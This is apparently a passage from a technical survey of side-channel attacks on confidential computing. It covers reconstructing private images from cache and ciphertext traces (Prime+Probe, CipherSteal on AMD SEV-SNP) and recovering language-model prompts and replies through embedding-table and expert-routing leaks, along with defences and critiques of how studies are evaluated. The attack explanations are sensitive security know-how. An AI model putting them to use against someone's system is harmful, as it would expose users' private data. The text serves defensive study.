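These methods find only the records that one recovery model relied on. If two functions leak the same fact, the model may use only one, so the other can look safe until a developer repairs the first and retrains the model. Leaks may also remain unfixed after they are found. FFmpeg's developers confirmed the findings but did not want to change the software, because code without side channels is hard to write and runs more slowly. They thought operating systems or hardware should deal with the problem.

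### Perception blinding

Yuan and colleagues proposed a cheaper defence, perception blinding, which hides a private image behind another image of the same kind. The user picks a mask, such as a photograph of somebody else's face, and mixes the two before the decoder or other media software processes the result:

i_blinded = α · i + β · i_mask, where α + β = 1 and β is much larger than α.

Let P be the operation that the media software carries out. The user calculates P(i_mask) in advance and recovers the wanted output from

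P(i) = (P(i_blinded) − β · P(i_mask)) / α.

For example, suppose α is 0.1, a private pixel is 200 and the mask's pixel is 100. The blinded pixel is 0.1·200 + 0.9·100 = 110. If the software leaves this value unchanged, the user recovers the private pixel as (110 − 0.9·100) / 0.1 = 200. The recovery model mostly reconstructs the face in the mask.

Using a face as the mask lowered the match rate from about 44% to 3.1% or less. Random noise or a picture of something else only lowered it to about 27%, since the recovery model can filter out patterns that do not look like a face. For text, the user inserts a common word such as "man" after every real word and removes it later. Inserting two such words after each real one cut the attack's accuracy on captions to below 2.5%. For chest X-rays, the F1 score for recovering the disease fell from 0.73 to below 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect attack.

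The method reduces picture quality. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers introduces an error of up to 0.5, and dividing by α enlarges it. The error can reach 5 brightness levels when α is 0.1 and 10 when α is 0.05. Yuan and colleagues saw noticeable noise at 0.05 and recommend a larger α.

The subtraction works only if P preserves sums, at least approximately. Unpacking an image does, but a neural network does not because it uses nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which also complicated masking against power attacks. In the hospital example, the enclave could unpack the blinded X-ray, subtract the mask with data-oblivious code, and then run the network on the plain image. Perception blinding would therefore protect the decoder but not the network, which would need its own defence.

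The defence also gives no guarantee like that of random masking, because the private image is still present in the blinded one, only fainter. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not stop attacks that recover individual bytes. They also consider an attacker who knows the mask and trains a new model on masked images, but argue that this would take considerable effort. It would probably take a few days, since collecting libjpeg traces for the Prime+Probe attack took 54 hours on one processor core and training took 10 hours.

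A stronger defence is oblivious RAM, which keeps shuffling the data in memory so that the addresses a program uses reveal nothing about the data. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to two leaky libjpeg functions, the match rate for faces fell from around 40% to 0.2%. However, the memory accesses for one image took several hours, compared with less than 100 milliseconds for ordinary processing.

### How much of the picture comes from the trace

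Call the private image X, its trace T and the reconstruction X̂. The recovery model learns about X only through T, so the three form a chain: X → T → X̂. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then applies:

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; T).

I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average number of bits B provides about A. The recovered picture cannot contain more information about the victim's image than the trace does, however good the recovery model is. Any further detail comes from what the model learned about typical images during training.

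Suppose a trace reveals only the pose and outline of a face, and there are 8 poses and 16 outlines, all equally common and independent. The trace then contains log₂(8 × 16) = 7 bits about the photograph, enough to narrow 12,800 photographs to about 100. The model still has to draw eyes, and if 70% of the training faces with this pose and outline have brown eyes, it will probably draw brown ones. It will be right about 70% of the time, even though the trace reveals nothing about this victim's eyes beyond what the pose and outline suggest. The model would draw the same picture for another person with the same pose and outline, however sharp the picture looked.

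Typical details can still be useful to an attacker. An outline with long hair makes it more likely that the person is a woman, and a model can learn this and draw a woman's face. In that case, the trace did leak some information about the person's sex.

The GAN in the 2021 study cannot add information about the victim, because its generator receives only the blurred reconstruction, not the trace. With the GAN, the share of correct matches for faces from cache lines fell slightly, from 50.0% to 47.3%, but for people in action it rose from 30.3% to 38.2%. On a different similarity measure, meant to be closer to human perception, the score for faces rose from 23.0% to 39.6%. The GAN seems to have made existing information easier for the measures to use, for instance by turning a dark vertical bar into a recognisable person.

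Typical images also affected the ages of the reconstructed faces. Only about 4% of the training faces looked 70 or older. When Yuan and colleagues reconstructed such faces from cache lines, a commercial face-analysis service put only 10% of the results in the right age group and placed nearly all the others in younger groups. For sex, the reconstruction agreed with the original for 87% of women and 61% of men. If the test faces had the same 60:40 ratio of women to men as the training faces, overall agreement was about 77%. Always guessing "woman" would give 60%, so the trace helps, but less than a reader would conclude from the 87% alone.

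The clearest case came from the autoencoder study. On one Intel cache, the attack on FFmpeg recovered the correct spoken digit 81.8% of the time, while every other Prime+Probe result for FFmpeg was below 16%. Yuan and colleagues listened to all 2,552 reconstructed clips and found that clips of the same digit sounded identical, although different people had spoken the originals. The model had learned to identify which of ten digits was in the trace and output a standard recording of it, so the attack had recovered only a label, as attacks on classifiers do.

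### Finding out what a recovery model has learned

A high score doesn't show which physical signal the model used, either. Cook, Drean and colleagues (2022), in *There's Always a Bigger Fish*, re-examined a well-known attack that identifies the website a person is visiting. The attacker's program repeatedly reads a block of memory as large as the processor's shared cache and records how fast it does so. A neural network then recognises websites from these recordings. Because the program fills the cache, researchers believed the information came from there.

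Cook and colleagues removed the memory reads from the attacker's program and had it just count as fast as it could, and the attack still worked. They then isolated the program from other activity, monitored the operating system, and traced most of the signal to interrupts, the short pauses in which a processor deals with events such as arriving network data. Loading a website causes a characteristic pattern of interrupts, and each one briefly stops the attacker's program too. The original attack did work, but a defence that protected only the cache would have done little against it.

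Boussam and Calleja Albillos (2025) raised similar doubts about attacks on encryption keys. They re-analysed a 2021 attack that had reportedly used deep learning to recover every bit of a key, and complained that some proposals for such attacks lacked an in-depth analysis of their limits or their advantages over ordinary statistical methods.

Zhang, Lai and Parampalli's *Demystifying ML-Assisted Side-Channel Analysis Framework* (2024) is a replication study of image reconstruction, written for the computer-security conference ACSAC. They published about 42 gigabytes of accompanying code and data as *ACSAC_ML_SCA_EVA Artifacts* (2024). ACSAC lists the paper among those whose code and data reviewers examined, but not among those whose results an independent party reproduced.

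### Checks for a sound reconstruction study

A study of image reconstruction needs a prior-only baseline, which measures how well the model does without the trace. Some matching tests have one built in. If a model ignored the trace and drew the same average face every time, the real photograph would be the closest match among 100 randomly chosen ones only 1% of the time. The matching scores of 2021 are therefore good evidence that the traces contained information about the images. They do not show how much of each picture is right, because picking one image out of 100 takes only about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100).

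Other tests need a separate measurement of how often matches occur by chance. The face-recognition service might accept two different people as the same person, particularly if one picture shows an average face. The oblivious-RAM experiment measures this because its traces contained no information about the faces. Its match rate was 0.2%, far below the attack's 44%. For voices, Yuan and colleagues counted a match whenever the similarity to the real speaker was above 50%. Comparing their match rate with the 1-in-184 chance of guessing the speaker is misleading, because a typical voice could pass the threshold for many of the speakers.

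The 0.02% baseline for text is also too low. Yuan and colleagues got it by feeding random numbers to a decoder trained on real traces, which produced almost no correct words. English is predictable enough that always guessing a common word such as "a" should do much better. The attack's accuracy of around 40% is probably well above a fair baseline, but the margin is smaller than it appears.

Shuffled traces would provide a fairer baseline. Researchers would pair each training image with another image's trace, train the same recovery model from scratch, and test it as usual. The model could still learn what typical images or sentences look like, but not how traces relate to images. Its score would be what the attack could achieve without the side channel. A quicker version keeps the model trained on correct traces and gives it the wrong person's trace at test time. If the picture still seems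 to match the victim, the test is too easy.

In the GAN study, Yuan and colleagues replaced the information from the trace with a fixed random distribution, and the reconstructed faces became unrecognisable. This shows that their model depends on the trace, but the test is not a fair baseline, because a model trained to generate faces without a trace could at least have produced a convincing average face.

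The people in the test data should also be different from those in the training data. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, and the 2021 study trained on 80,000 of roughly 200,000 photographs, selected at random. On average, a celebrity in the test set had seven or eight other photographs in the training set. A model could learn these faces in training and use them to fill in details, which it could not do for someone absent from the training set. The video test avoided this problem by using 20 people for training and five others for testing, and the attack still matched 38.2% of the test frames from cache lines. The autoencoder study also used different speakers for training and testing in its audio experiments, and the sizes of its face sets match CelebA's standard split, in which no celebrity appears in more than one set.

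The same applies to image classes. Every class in the mixed collection of 100 appeared in both the training and test data, so even the 4.4% figure may overstate how well the attack would work on classes absent from the training data.

Finally, the model should work on a second machine, because a network can learn features of one computer that are unrelated to the victim's data. Yuan and colleagues ran Prime+Probe on both Intel and AMD processors, but the traces were too different for one model to work on both. A libjpeg trace from one of the caches had about 780 entries on Intel and 5,750 on AMD. An attacker who trains a model on their own computer and uses it against a different one may lose much of the accuracy. A malicious cloud provider doesn't have this problem, since it can collect its training traces on the machine that will process the victim's data.

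## 2021 to 2025: unchanged ciphertext reveals the inputs of shielded networks

By 2021, removing the branches that depend on the data, as Grover and colleagues had done, seemed enough to run a neural network privately, because page faults and cache use would then look the same for every X-ray. The face-reconstruction studies of 2021 therefore targeted image decoders instead of neural networks.

The recipe controls where a program writes, but not what it writes. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a host can still recover a network's input if it can see which encrypted memory blocks change after a write. The attack needs only one run of the network on the victim's image and doesn't need the network's weights or architecture.

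### Why the same value gives the same ciphertext

Programs read and write memory in small pieces and in any order, so the processor has to encrypt each piece separately. AMD's SEV-SNP uses blocks of 16 bytes. A safer scheme would mix a new counter value into every write, so that no value ever encrypted the same way twice, but the processor would then have to store a counter for every block. Yuan and colleagues explain that this takes too much space when a TEE protects a large memory, so designers leave the counters out. The result is deterministic encryption:

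c = ENC(m ⊕ T(P)) ⊕ T(P).

Here m is the 16-byte block, ENC is the AES cipher with the virtual machine's secret key, and P is the block's physical address. The symbol ⊕ is XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits of two binary numbers differ. T(P), the tweak, is a mask that the processor calculates from the address. AMD's newer chips also mix in a random number, which changes only when the machine restarts.

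To see the effect, take blocks of four bits instead of 128. Suppose the tweak at one address is 0110 and the cipher turns 0110 into 1011. A program that stores 0000 there produces

c = ENC(0000 ⊕ 0110) ⊕ 0110 = 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

Every later zero at this address also becomes 1101. At another address, the tweak might be 0011, which the cipher turns into 0100. A zero there becomes 0100 ⊕ 0011 = 0111. The tweak therefore hides whether two addresses hold the same value, but not whether the same value was written twice to one address.

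A longer key does not affect this leak. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) note in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD moved from 128-bit to 256-bit AES keys with its Genoa processors, but that the tweak is still deterministic.

An observer cannot decrypt the ciphertext 1101 but can still draw conclusions from it. AMD (2022) describes two in its guidance for software developers. If a program writes to an address and the ciphertext stays the same, the value has not changed. If the observer knows that the program stored a zero at some moment, they can note the ciphertext and recognise later zeros at the same address.

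### A zero written over a zero

ReLU outputs many zeros, and programs usually fill new memory with zeros before using it. Suppose a layer has four neurons whose four-byte outputs together fill one 16-byte block, which starts as all zeros.

| Neuron's weighted sum | What ReLU writes | What was there before | Ciphertext of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | Changes |
| −1.1 | 0 | 0 | Stays the same |
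| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | Changes |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | Stays the same |

Writing 1 for a change and 0 for no change gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Grover and colleagues' attacker got the same kind of list from ReLU's branch, but here the program can leak it without a branch, so their repair does not help.

The example assumes that the observer can check the block after every write. Values often stay in the processor's caches before reaching main memory, so a real observer may have fewer chances to check. An observer who checked once, after all four writes, would learn only whether all four outputs were zero.

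Yuan and colleagues looked for these leaks by running networks on different inputs and checking which addresses showed different patterns of change. They tested two compilers, Glow and TVM, which turn a network into a standalone program. Nearly every layer leaked in Glow's programs. Glow computes ReLU with a single "maximum" instruction and then writes the result over zeros, as in the example.

TVM merges ReLU with the layer before it, which prevents many of these cases. But the zeros are still in the data, and TVM's programs often copy data into new, zero-filled memory to rearrange it. Copying a zero there leaves the ciphertext unchanged, so the information leaks at that step instead. PyTorch and TensorFlow, which run a network step by step without compiling it into a standalone program, leaked from basic operations such as adding and copying.

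### From encryption keys to images

In *CIPHERLEAKS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) discovered the ciphertext side channel on AMD's SEV. They used it to steal private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though its RSA and ECDSA code was constant-time. They did this by watching for changes in the encrypted page of memory where the processor saves the contents of its registers when a virtual machine pauses.

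AMD responded by scrambling the register values before saving them, with a different scrambling value at each pause. This protects only the saved registers. A follow-up study, *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, showed that the same kind of attack can use any page of the virtual machine's memory, including those where ordinary programs keep their working data.

Keys are easy to recover through this channel. If a program adds the bits of a key to a stored total one at a time, the total and its ciphertext change only when the bit is 1, so each observation gives the attacker one bit of the key.

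An image is harder to recover than a key. The number that a network writes to memory usually combines many pixels, each with 256 possible values, and the attacker learns only whether it equals the previous number at that address, so much of the picture is lost. But a face is still recognisable with part of the background missing, whereas an attacker needs nearly every bit of a key. Pixels also depend on one another, unlike the random bits of a key, so knowing half a face considerably narrows down the other half.

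### How CipherSteal turns a trace into a picture

The attacker is the host, which can also send its own images to the network like any customer. For each image x, it ignores the network's answer and records a trace c, which contains a list of ones and zeros for every memory address the network writes to. These pairs of traces and images are the profiling data for the recovery model.

CipherSteal first trains a neural network T to turn a trace into a picture. Because the trace lacks some of the details, the result, h = T(c), is usually a blurred version of the original. The attack then looks for a sharp picture x* that could have produced this blur. In terms of probability, it wants the x* with the highest p(x*|h), the probability of the picture given the blur. Bayes' theorem gives

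p(x*|h) = p(h|x*) · p(x*) / p(h).

The blur h is known, so p(h) is the same for every candidate picture, and the attacker only has to maximise p(h|x*) · p(x*). The first factor measures how likely the blur is given the picture, and the second measures how realistic the picture is.

Suppose two candidates show the same face, one with a cap and one without, and caps have no effect on the target network. Both candidates then have the same p(h|x*), say 0.3. If 5% of faces in the attacker's collection wear caps, the scores are 0.3 · 0.05 = 0.015 with the cap and 0.3 · 0.95 = 0.285 without it, so the attack produces the face without the cap. A meaningless pattern of dots might fit the blur even better, but its p(x*) would be almost zero.

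Splitting the problem this way makes it easier to learn. A model that sharpens a blur directly has to fill in the missing details, and rules for restoring a cat's ears don't help with a car's wheels. Removing details varies less from picture to picture, since it depends mostly on what the target network ignores. The model of realistic pictures depends only on the attacker's own collection, so the attacker can reuse it against other networks.

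A second network, I, learns to remove the details. The attacker trains it together with T by minimising

L(x, T(c)) + L(I(x), T(c)),

where L measures the difference between two pictures. The first term teaches T to draw the original image from the trace. The second teaches I to turn the original image into the same blur that T produces. For handwritten digits, L is the average squared difference between pixels. For more complicated pictures, Yuan and colleagues shrank both pictures to several sizes and averaged the differences.

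The realistic pictures come from a generative adversarial network, the same type of model that sharpened faces in 2021. Its generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture. During the attack, the computer searches for the z that minimises

L(h, I(G(z))).

G generates a sharp picture from z, and I blurs it. The computer compares the result with the blurred picture from the victim's trace and adjusts z to bring the two closer. The final G(z) is the reconstruction. G represents p(x*) because it can produce only pictures like those it was trained on, and the comparison represents p(h|x*).

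Yuan and colleagues also tried diffusion models, which often generate better images, but these sometimes led the search towards invalid pictures. T alone recovered digits accurately, but faces, chest X-rays and photographs of objects were usually unrecognisable without the search.

The attack required little computation. Training T and I on one ordinary graphics card took about 15 minutes for digits and up to 5 hours for photographs of 100 kinds of object. Recovering about 100 images then took less than a second.

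### What the scores measure

Yuan and colleagues used two main measures for a user's images. One, prediction consistency, is the share of recovered images for which the target network gives the same answer as for the originals. When a network produces a list of numbers instead of a class, a recovered image counts as consistent if its list is closer to the original's than a randomly chosen image's list is, so guessing would score 50%.

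Prediction consistency is a poor measure of how closely a reconstruction resembles the original image, because an attack that recognised a 7 and always drew the same 7 would score well. The similarity test measures this resemblance. Like the matching test of 2021, it checks whether the original is the closest match among 100 images, but here all 100 belong to the same class. A reconstructed 7 must therefore resemble the original more than it resembles 99 other 7s. Guessing would again succeed 1% of the time.

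They also varied the images that the attacker could practise on. An attacker with full knowledge has images from every class that the network recognises, but never the victim's own images. One with partial knowledge has images from only some of the classes. One with zero knowledge has no images from those classes, only images of the same general kind, such as healthy chest X-rays for attacking a network that diagnoses diseases.

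### Results for handwritten digits

The target was a LeNet network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. This table gives the prediction consistency for users' images.

| How the network runs | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled with TVM | 97.3% | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| Compiled with Glow | 97.9% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| PyTorch | 66.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| TensorFlow | 60.5% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
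| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The columns are not directly comparable because, in the zero-knowledge setting, the target network recognised only the digits 0 to 4, which made guessing easier, and the attacker had only the digits 5 to 9.

The zero-knowledge results are nevertheless the most convincing in the table. A recovery model that had learned little from the traces would produce digits like those in its training data, which were 5 to 9. With the compiled networks, CipherSteal produced the correct digit from 0 to 4 about 98% of the time, so the shapes must have come from the traces. The similarity scores also support this, at 98.3% for Glow and 69.3% for PyTorch with full knowledge.

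PyTorch and TensorFlow leaked less than compiled programs, though not by design. They spread data over more memory, whereas compiled programs reuse memory more tightly and so more often overwrite a value with an identical one. PyTorch also splits work across several threads whose timing varies, which adds random changes to the trace.

### Emulated traces and missing writes

None of the traces behind these digit scores came from a real confidential virtual machine. Yuan and colleagues wanted to use SEV-Step, which can follow a program on AMD hardware one instruction at a time, but it relied on an old version of Linux that did not work with the current SEV-SNP firmware. Instead, they recorded the memory writes with Pin, the Intel monitoring tool that the 2021 studies also used, and calculated which ciphertexts would have changed. They report that Pin and SEV-Step gave identical results on the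 programs that SEV-Step could still handle.

Real traces would probably have gaps, because SEV-Step uses a timer and several instructions can run between two interruptions. To test the effect of gaps, the researchers kept only every 16th or every 64th write from the Glow program. Using one of the network's early layers, the attack with full knowledge still reached 92.9% with every 16th write and 83.9% with every 64th. Using a later layer, it reached 90.9% and 60.3%. Early layers hold more of the original picture, so losing writes matters less there.

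This suggests the attack is fairly robust, but the gaps were regular. An attacker on a busy server would miss an unpredictable number of writes each time, and the recovery model would have to infer which records belong together.

Following every instruction was too slow for a larger network, a vision transformer, so the attack used the logger from the CipherLeaks work, which records only the last write to each page before the program moves to another page. With full knowledge, the prediction consistency for digits was 67.1% with Glow and 65.6% with PyTorch, and the similarity score was about 38% for both.

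The coarser logger may not account for the whole drop from 98%, because the network had also changed and Yuan and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. For PyTorch, prediction consistency barely fell compared with LeNet, while similarity fell from 69.3% to 38.0%. The attack could still identify the digit about as often, but it lost much of the handwriting.

### Faces and chest X-rays

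With emulated traces, CipherSteal also worked on more complicated images.

| Images and attacker's knowledge | Prediction consistency, Glow | Prediction consistency, PyTorch | Similarity, Glow | Similarity, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, none of the same people | 98.3% | 82.4% | 87.3% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays, healthy patients only | 78.1% | 68.8% | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Chest X-rays, 7 of 14 diseases | 90.1% | 77.1% | 84.5% | 63.9% |
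| Videos of people in action, all six actions | 43.4% | 33.9% | 51.5% | 37.2% |

The similarity score of 87.3% is better evidence than the 98.3% for faces, because guessing would score 1% on the similarity test and 50% on the other.

For chest X-rays, guessing evenly among 14 diseases would be right about 7% of the time. If one disease is much more common than the others, always guessing that one would do better, but the study doesn't report how much better. A score of 78% is still alarming, because the attacker had practised only on X-rays of healthy lungs. In the hospital example, the host could often reconstruct an X-ray that leads to the same diagnosis as the original.

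Page-level logging of the vision transformer again gave lower scores. For X-rays, with training images of seven diseases, prediction consistency was a little over 50% and similarity was about 26%. For faces of unfamiliar people, prediction consistency was 77.7% with Glow and similarity was 51.2%.

Yuan and colleagues inspected 500 recovered faces by eye and describe four that differed greatly from the originals. Two were missing a cap, and the other two were missing some lettering. Face recognition depends little on either detail, and both are unusual in photographs of faces, so neither the trace nor the generator supplied them. Yuan and colleagues say that such details are often not private, but the lettering on somebody's clothes could name their employer, and an attacker could not tell from the reconstruction that it was missing.

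As with the faces in 2021, the generator may also add typical details that were not in the original image, and an invented shadow in an X-ray could matter more than a missing cap.

The attacker needs training images of roughly the same kind as the private inputs, so a model trained on faces cannot reconstruct X-rays. But Yuan and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures of raccoons using photographs from ImageNet, which they say has no raccoon class. This probably worked because dogs and other animals in ImageNet also have fur, legs and a tail.

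### Changing the weights is not enough

A company may adjust its network after the attacker has collected the profiling traces. Yuan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the digit networks (training them a little further), which changed 79.6% of the weights on average. The attack worked as well as before, with 97.9% prediction consistency for Glow and 70.7% for PyTorch.

They suggest that the trace depends mainly on how the network makes its decisions, which fine-tuning doesn't change. This is plausible. If fine-tuning moves a neuron's sum from −1.1 to −1.0, for example, ReLU still writes a zero and the ciphertext doesn't change. The trace changes only where a neuron's sum crosses zero. Replacing the network with a different one did stop the attack, until the attacker profiled the new network.

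The attack can also recover training images if the company trains its network inside the TEE. Yuan and colleagues used recovered digits to train a copy of the Glow network, and the copy agreed with the original on 98.3% of users' images. They used a similar copy of the chest X-ray network to design small changes to X-rays, and the original network classified 12% of the altered images as "benign". A standard attack without a copy never achieved this, although they allowed it only 20 queries per image.

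### Who can see the ciphertext

On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can read the ciphertext unless the owner has switched on a newer protection. SEV-SNP checks every attempt by the hypervisor to write to a protected page but not attempts to read one, because the designers relied on encryption to protect the contents. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) released a toolkit that measures side channels on AMD hardware in current use. The toolkit can reveal when the ciphertext at a memory location changes (*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, 2026).

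Someone with physical access can instead record the signals on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory. This route matters for Intel's hardware because Yuan and colleagues experimented on AMD's platform and did not show host software reading ciphertext on an Intel one. Recent Intel processors encrypt SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines with the same technology, and Yuan and colleagues list both among the TEEs with deterministic encryption. *CipherGuard* (2025) warns that bus snooping extends the attack to any TEE with such encryption. Researchers demonstrated practical attacks on the bus in 2025, although it had long been considered too difficult a target for most attackers.

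Older SGX processors hid repeated values, so in this respect Intel's move to larger protected memories made the newer ones weaker.

Two attacks from 2025 work without waiting for the program to write to the same address twice. SEV-SNP lets the host move a virtual machine's pages in memory, and the processor re-encrypts them for their new addresses. *Relocate-Vote* uses this to compare values from different parts of memory and count how often each occurs. Since programs store some values far more often than others, these frequencies help to identify the values. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used page moves to test guesses about the contents of memory and recovered encryption keys and passwords. The frequency method might work well on a network's memory, which contains many zeros.

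### Hiding the ciphertext

AMD introduced a hardware defense called ciphertext hiding with its Zen 5 processors. The encryption stays the same, but the processor no longer lets other software read the ciphertext. According to Christopherson (2025), who submitted support for the feature to Linux 6.18, the host reads a block filled with ones regardless of what the memory contains. Host software cannot collect the traces CipherSteal uses because it has no ciphertext to compare.

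The feature is optional, and whoever runs the machine has to enable it. A customer can require it to be on before their virtual machine starts, and can check this in the attestation report. In the hospital example, the hospital could refuse to upload an X-ray unless the feature is on.

Christopherson says that ciphertext hiding makes the host less flexible. Each protected virtual machine needs an identification number, and a processor typically has a few hundred of these numbers. With ciphertext hiding on, the host must reserve some numbers for SEV-SNP machines and others for machines that use an older version of SEV, and neither type can use the other's.

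Ciphertext hiding does not protect against a probe on the memory bus, because the same ciphertext still travels along it. Page faults and running time also remain observable. AMD's security bulletin on *SNPeek* (2026), the toolkit by Zhang and colleagues, says that the new features address visible ciphertext and hardware performance counters. It classes all the demonstrated side channels as known and outside the threat model, and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms. That advice is sensible for page faults, but it does not help when a ReLU writes a zero over a zero, because the unchanged ciphertext still reveals that the value stayed the same.

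### Varying what a program writes

On older processors, or against an attacker on the bus, the program itself has to make sure that the ciphertext changes with every write. AMD's 2022 guidance suggests several ways to do this, including padding, in which the program stores a counter next to the data and increases it each time it writes. For example, a block could hold 8 bytes of data and an 8-byte counter. The whole block then encrypts differently each time, even if the data stays the same. If a network's outputs are four-byte numbers, each block would hold two of them instead of four, so they would need twice as much memory.

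Masking takes less space. Before storing 128 bytes of data, the program picks a random 16-byte number, XORs it with each of the eight 16-byte blocks, and stores the number elsewhere, which adds 12.5% to the memory used. The program must pick a new random number for every write and undo the mask before using the data.

AMD also suggests writing a result to a new address instead of overwriting the old value. This works well for encryption code that swaps two numbers or leaves them in place, depending on a key bit. It would not work for ReLU if the new memory were full of zeros, as TVM's copying shows.

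Making such changes by hand is tedious, so researchers have built tools for it. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues (2022) developed Cipherfix, which hardens existing programs without their source code. *CipherGuard* makes the changes during compilation instead, and reports an average overhead of 2.4 to 16.8 times for Cipherfix's most efficient version. *Zebrafix* (2025) interleaves data in memory with other values so that the ciphertext changes. These tools were designed mainly for encryption code, which handles small amounts of very sensitive data. Yuan and colleagues doubt that Cipherfix would work directly on a neural network, because it looks for patterns that occur in encryption code.

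They suggest measures with less overhead that take advantage of how networks work, but do not test them. A program could keep more intermediate results in registers, so that it writes less to memory. It could also fill unused memory with random numbers instead of zeros. In the example with four neurons, all four writes would then change the ciphertext. The program would have to refill the memory with random numbers before every image, however, because writing a zero over a zero left from the last image would not change the ciphertext.

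Another suggestion is to add a tiny random amount to every result. A neuron that would have written 0 twice might write 0.00000003 and then 0.00000008, which changes the ciphertext but should rarely change the diagnosis. The difficulty is finding an amount of noise that hides the repeats without making the network less accurate.

Changing the encryption scheme for every program at once may add less overhead than repairing programs one by one. *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* (Peters, Alich and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of adding counters or nonces (numbers used only once) and reports an overall performance overhead of about 2%.

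## 2025 to 2026: memory accesses reveal the prompts and replies of language models

The leaks in image networks came from details of the code, such as a branch in ReLU or a zero written over a zero. Language models have a more basic problem, because they have to turn text into numbers and back, and the quickest way to do this is to look up each token in a table. The memory address then depends on the token, so the program is not data-oblivious even if all its arithmetic is.

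A chatbot uses such tables in three places. A tokeniser looks up each piece of the prompt to find its token number, the model looks up the list of numbers that represents this token, and a detokeniser looks up the text of each token in the reply. Many newer models also save time by running only some of their parts. Some send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and some skip neurons whose output is zero. The text also affects which parts run.

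### One table row for each token

The table inside the model is called the embedding table. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, it has 32,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each row contains 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 8,192 bytes, so the row for token t, W[t], starts 8,192 · t bytes after the start of the table.

Suppose token 5,000 is "tumour". When the word appears in a prompt, the program reads the row that starts at byte 40,960,000. An observer who sees this address divides it by the row size, 8,192 bytes, to get 5,000 and finds "tumour" in the public vocabulary, without any recovery model. A row is twice as large as a 4-kilobyte page, so page faults alone would be precise enough to identify the token.

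Mathematically, the lookup multiplies the table by a list that has a 1 for the right token and a 0 for every other. The full multiplication would access every row, whatever the token was. Programs read only the token's row because the other 31,999 contribute nothing to the result.

The model also takes each token of its reply as input before generating the next one, so accesses to the same table leak the reply.

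### Watching the embedding table from another program

In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered both prompts and replies in this way on an ordinary desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and no TEE. The observer was another program on the same computer that had no administrator rights and did not interact with the chatbot. In the main tests, the chatbot used models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 and ran in llama.cpp, a popular program for using language models on personal computers.

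The attack, Flush+Reload, works when two programs share the same copy of some data in memory, here the model file. The spy removes a row of the table from the processor's caches, waits, and then times a read of that row. A fast read means the chatbot used the row during the wait.

The spy misses some tokens and falsely detects others. But a chatbot generates tokens at a steady rate, about 100 a second in one example, while false detections come at random times. A gap twice the usual length suggests a missing token, and an unusually short one suggests a false detection. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to reconstruct the reply from the detected tokens and the gaps between them. They trained it on artificial traces, so they did not have to profile the victim's computer.

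Prompts are harder to recover than replies because the model processes all their tokens at once, and the spy sees them in a scrambled order that makes "A chased B" look the same as "B chased A". Gao and colleagues gave the scrambled tokens and the recovered reply to another fine-tuned language model, which produced a plausible order. The reply helps because it often repeats part of the prompt.

On average, the recovered replies differed from the originals by 5.2% of their characters, and the prompts by 17.3%. Short prompts were recovered much more accurately than long ones. With Llama 3.1, character similarity was 89.5% for prompts of about 19 tokens but 33.2% for prompts of about 180. Gao and colleagues still count the attack as successful on all of those long prompts, because their test of success compares general meaning. An attacker would learn the topic of a long prompt but could not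 reliably tell who did what to whom.

In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used the same technique to recover replies, but not prompts, on shared hardware where a graphics chip ran the model. The spy again had no special rights, and there was no TEE. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that the leak depends on a feature of Nvidia's software that lets the processor and the graphics chip share memory.

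The main difficulty was that a language model moves so much data that it soon pushes the table rows out of the cache. A spy who monitors more tokens takes longer to check each one and misses more of them. For example, if the monitored tokens make up 50% of a reply and the spy catches 80% of them, the spy recovers 40% of the text. A longer list might cover 70% of the reply, but if the spy catches only half of those tokens, the spy recovers 35%.

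From a single run, Adiletta and Sunar recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text and 80% to 90% of an API key, a random password that programs use to identify themselves. The key was easier to recover because it draws on a much smaller set of tokens. Recovering it is also stronger evidence of a leak, since nobody can guess a random password from context.

### Choosing between experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. A router scores the experts for every token and runs only those with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 experts per layer and uses six of them for each token, which reduces the computation by 85%.

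There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts out of 64, far more than there are tokens in any vocabulary. But similar tokens go to similar sets of experts. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) found 333 experts whose use differed significantly between the tokens "I" and ";", but only 87 between the digits "1" and "2".

The attacks on prompts and replies differ because the model processes the two differently. It handles a reply one token at a time, so an observer can see which experts each token used. For a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert and processes each group together, so the observer sees only how many tokens each expert received. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the three tokens of a prompt use experts 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 1 and 3. The observer sees the loads (3, 0, 2, 1), which would be the same if the tokens came in any other order.

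Ding and colleagues therefore did not try to recover whole prompts. They trained a classifier to pick out private facts, such as which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. Guessing evenly would be right 0.86% of the time. These are the results with expert loads recorded directly from the software:

| Type of prompt | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
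|---|---|---|---|
| Short form with the details filled in | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
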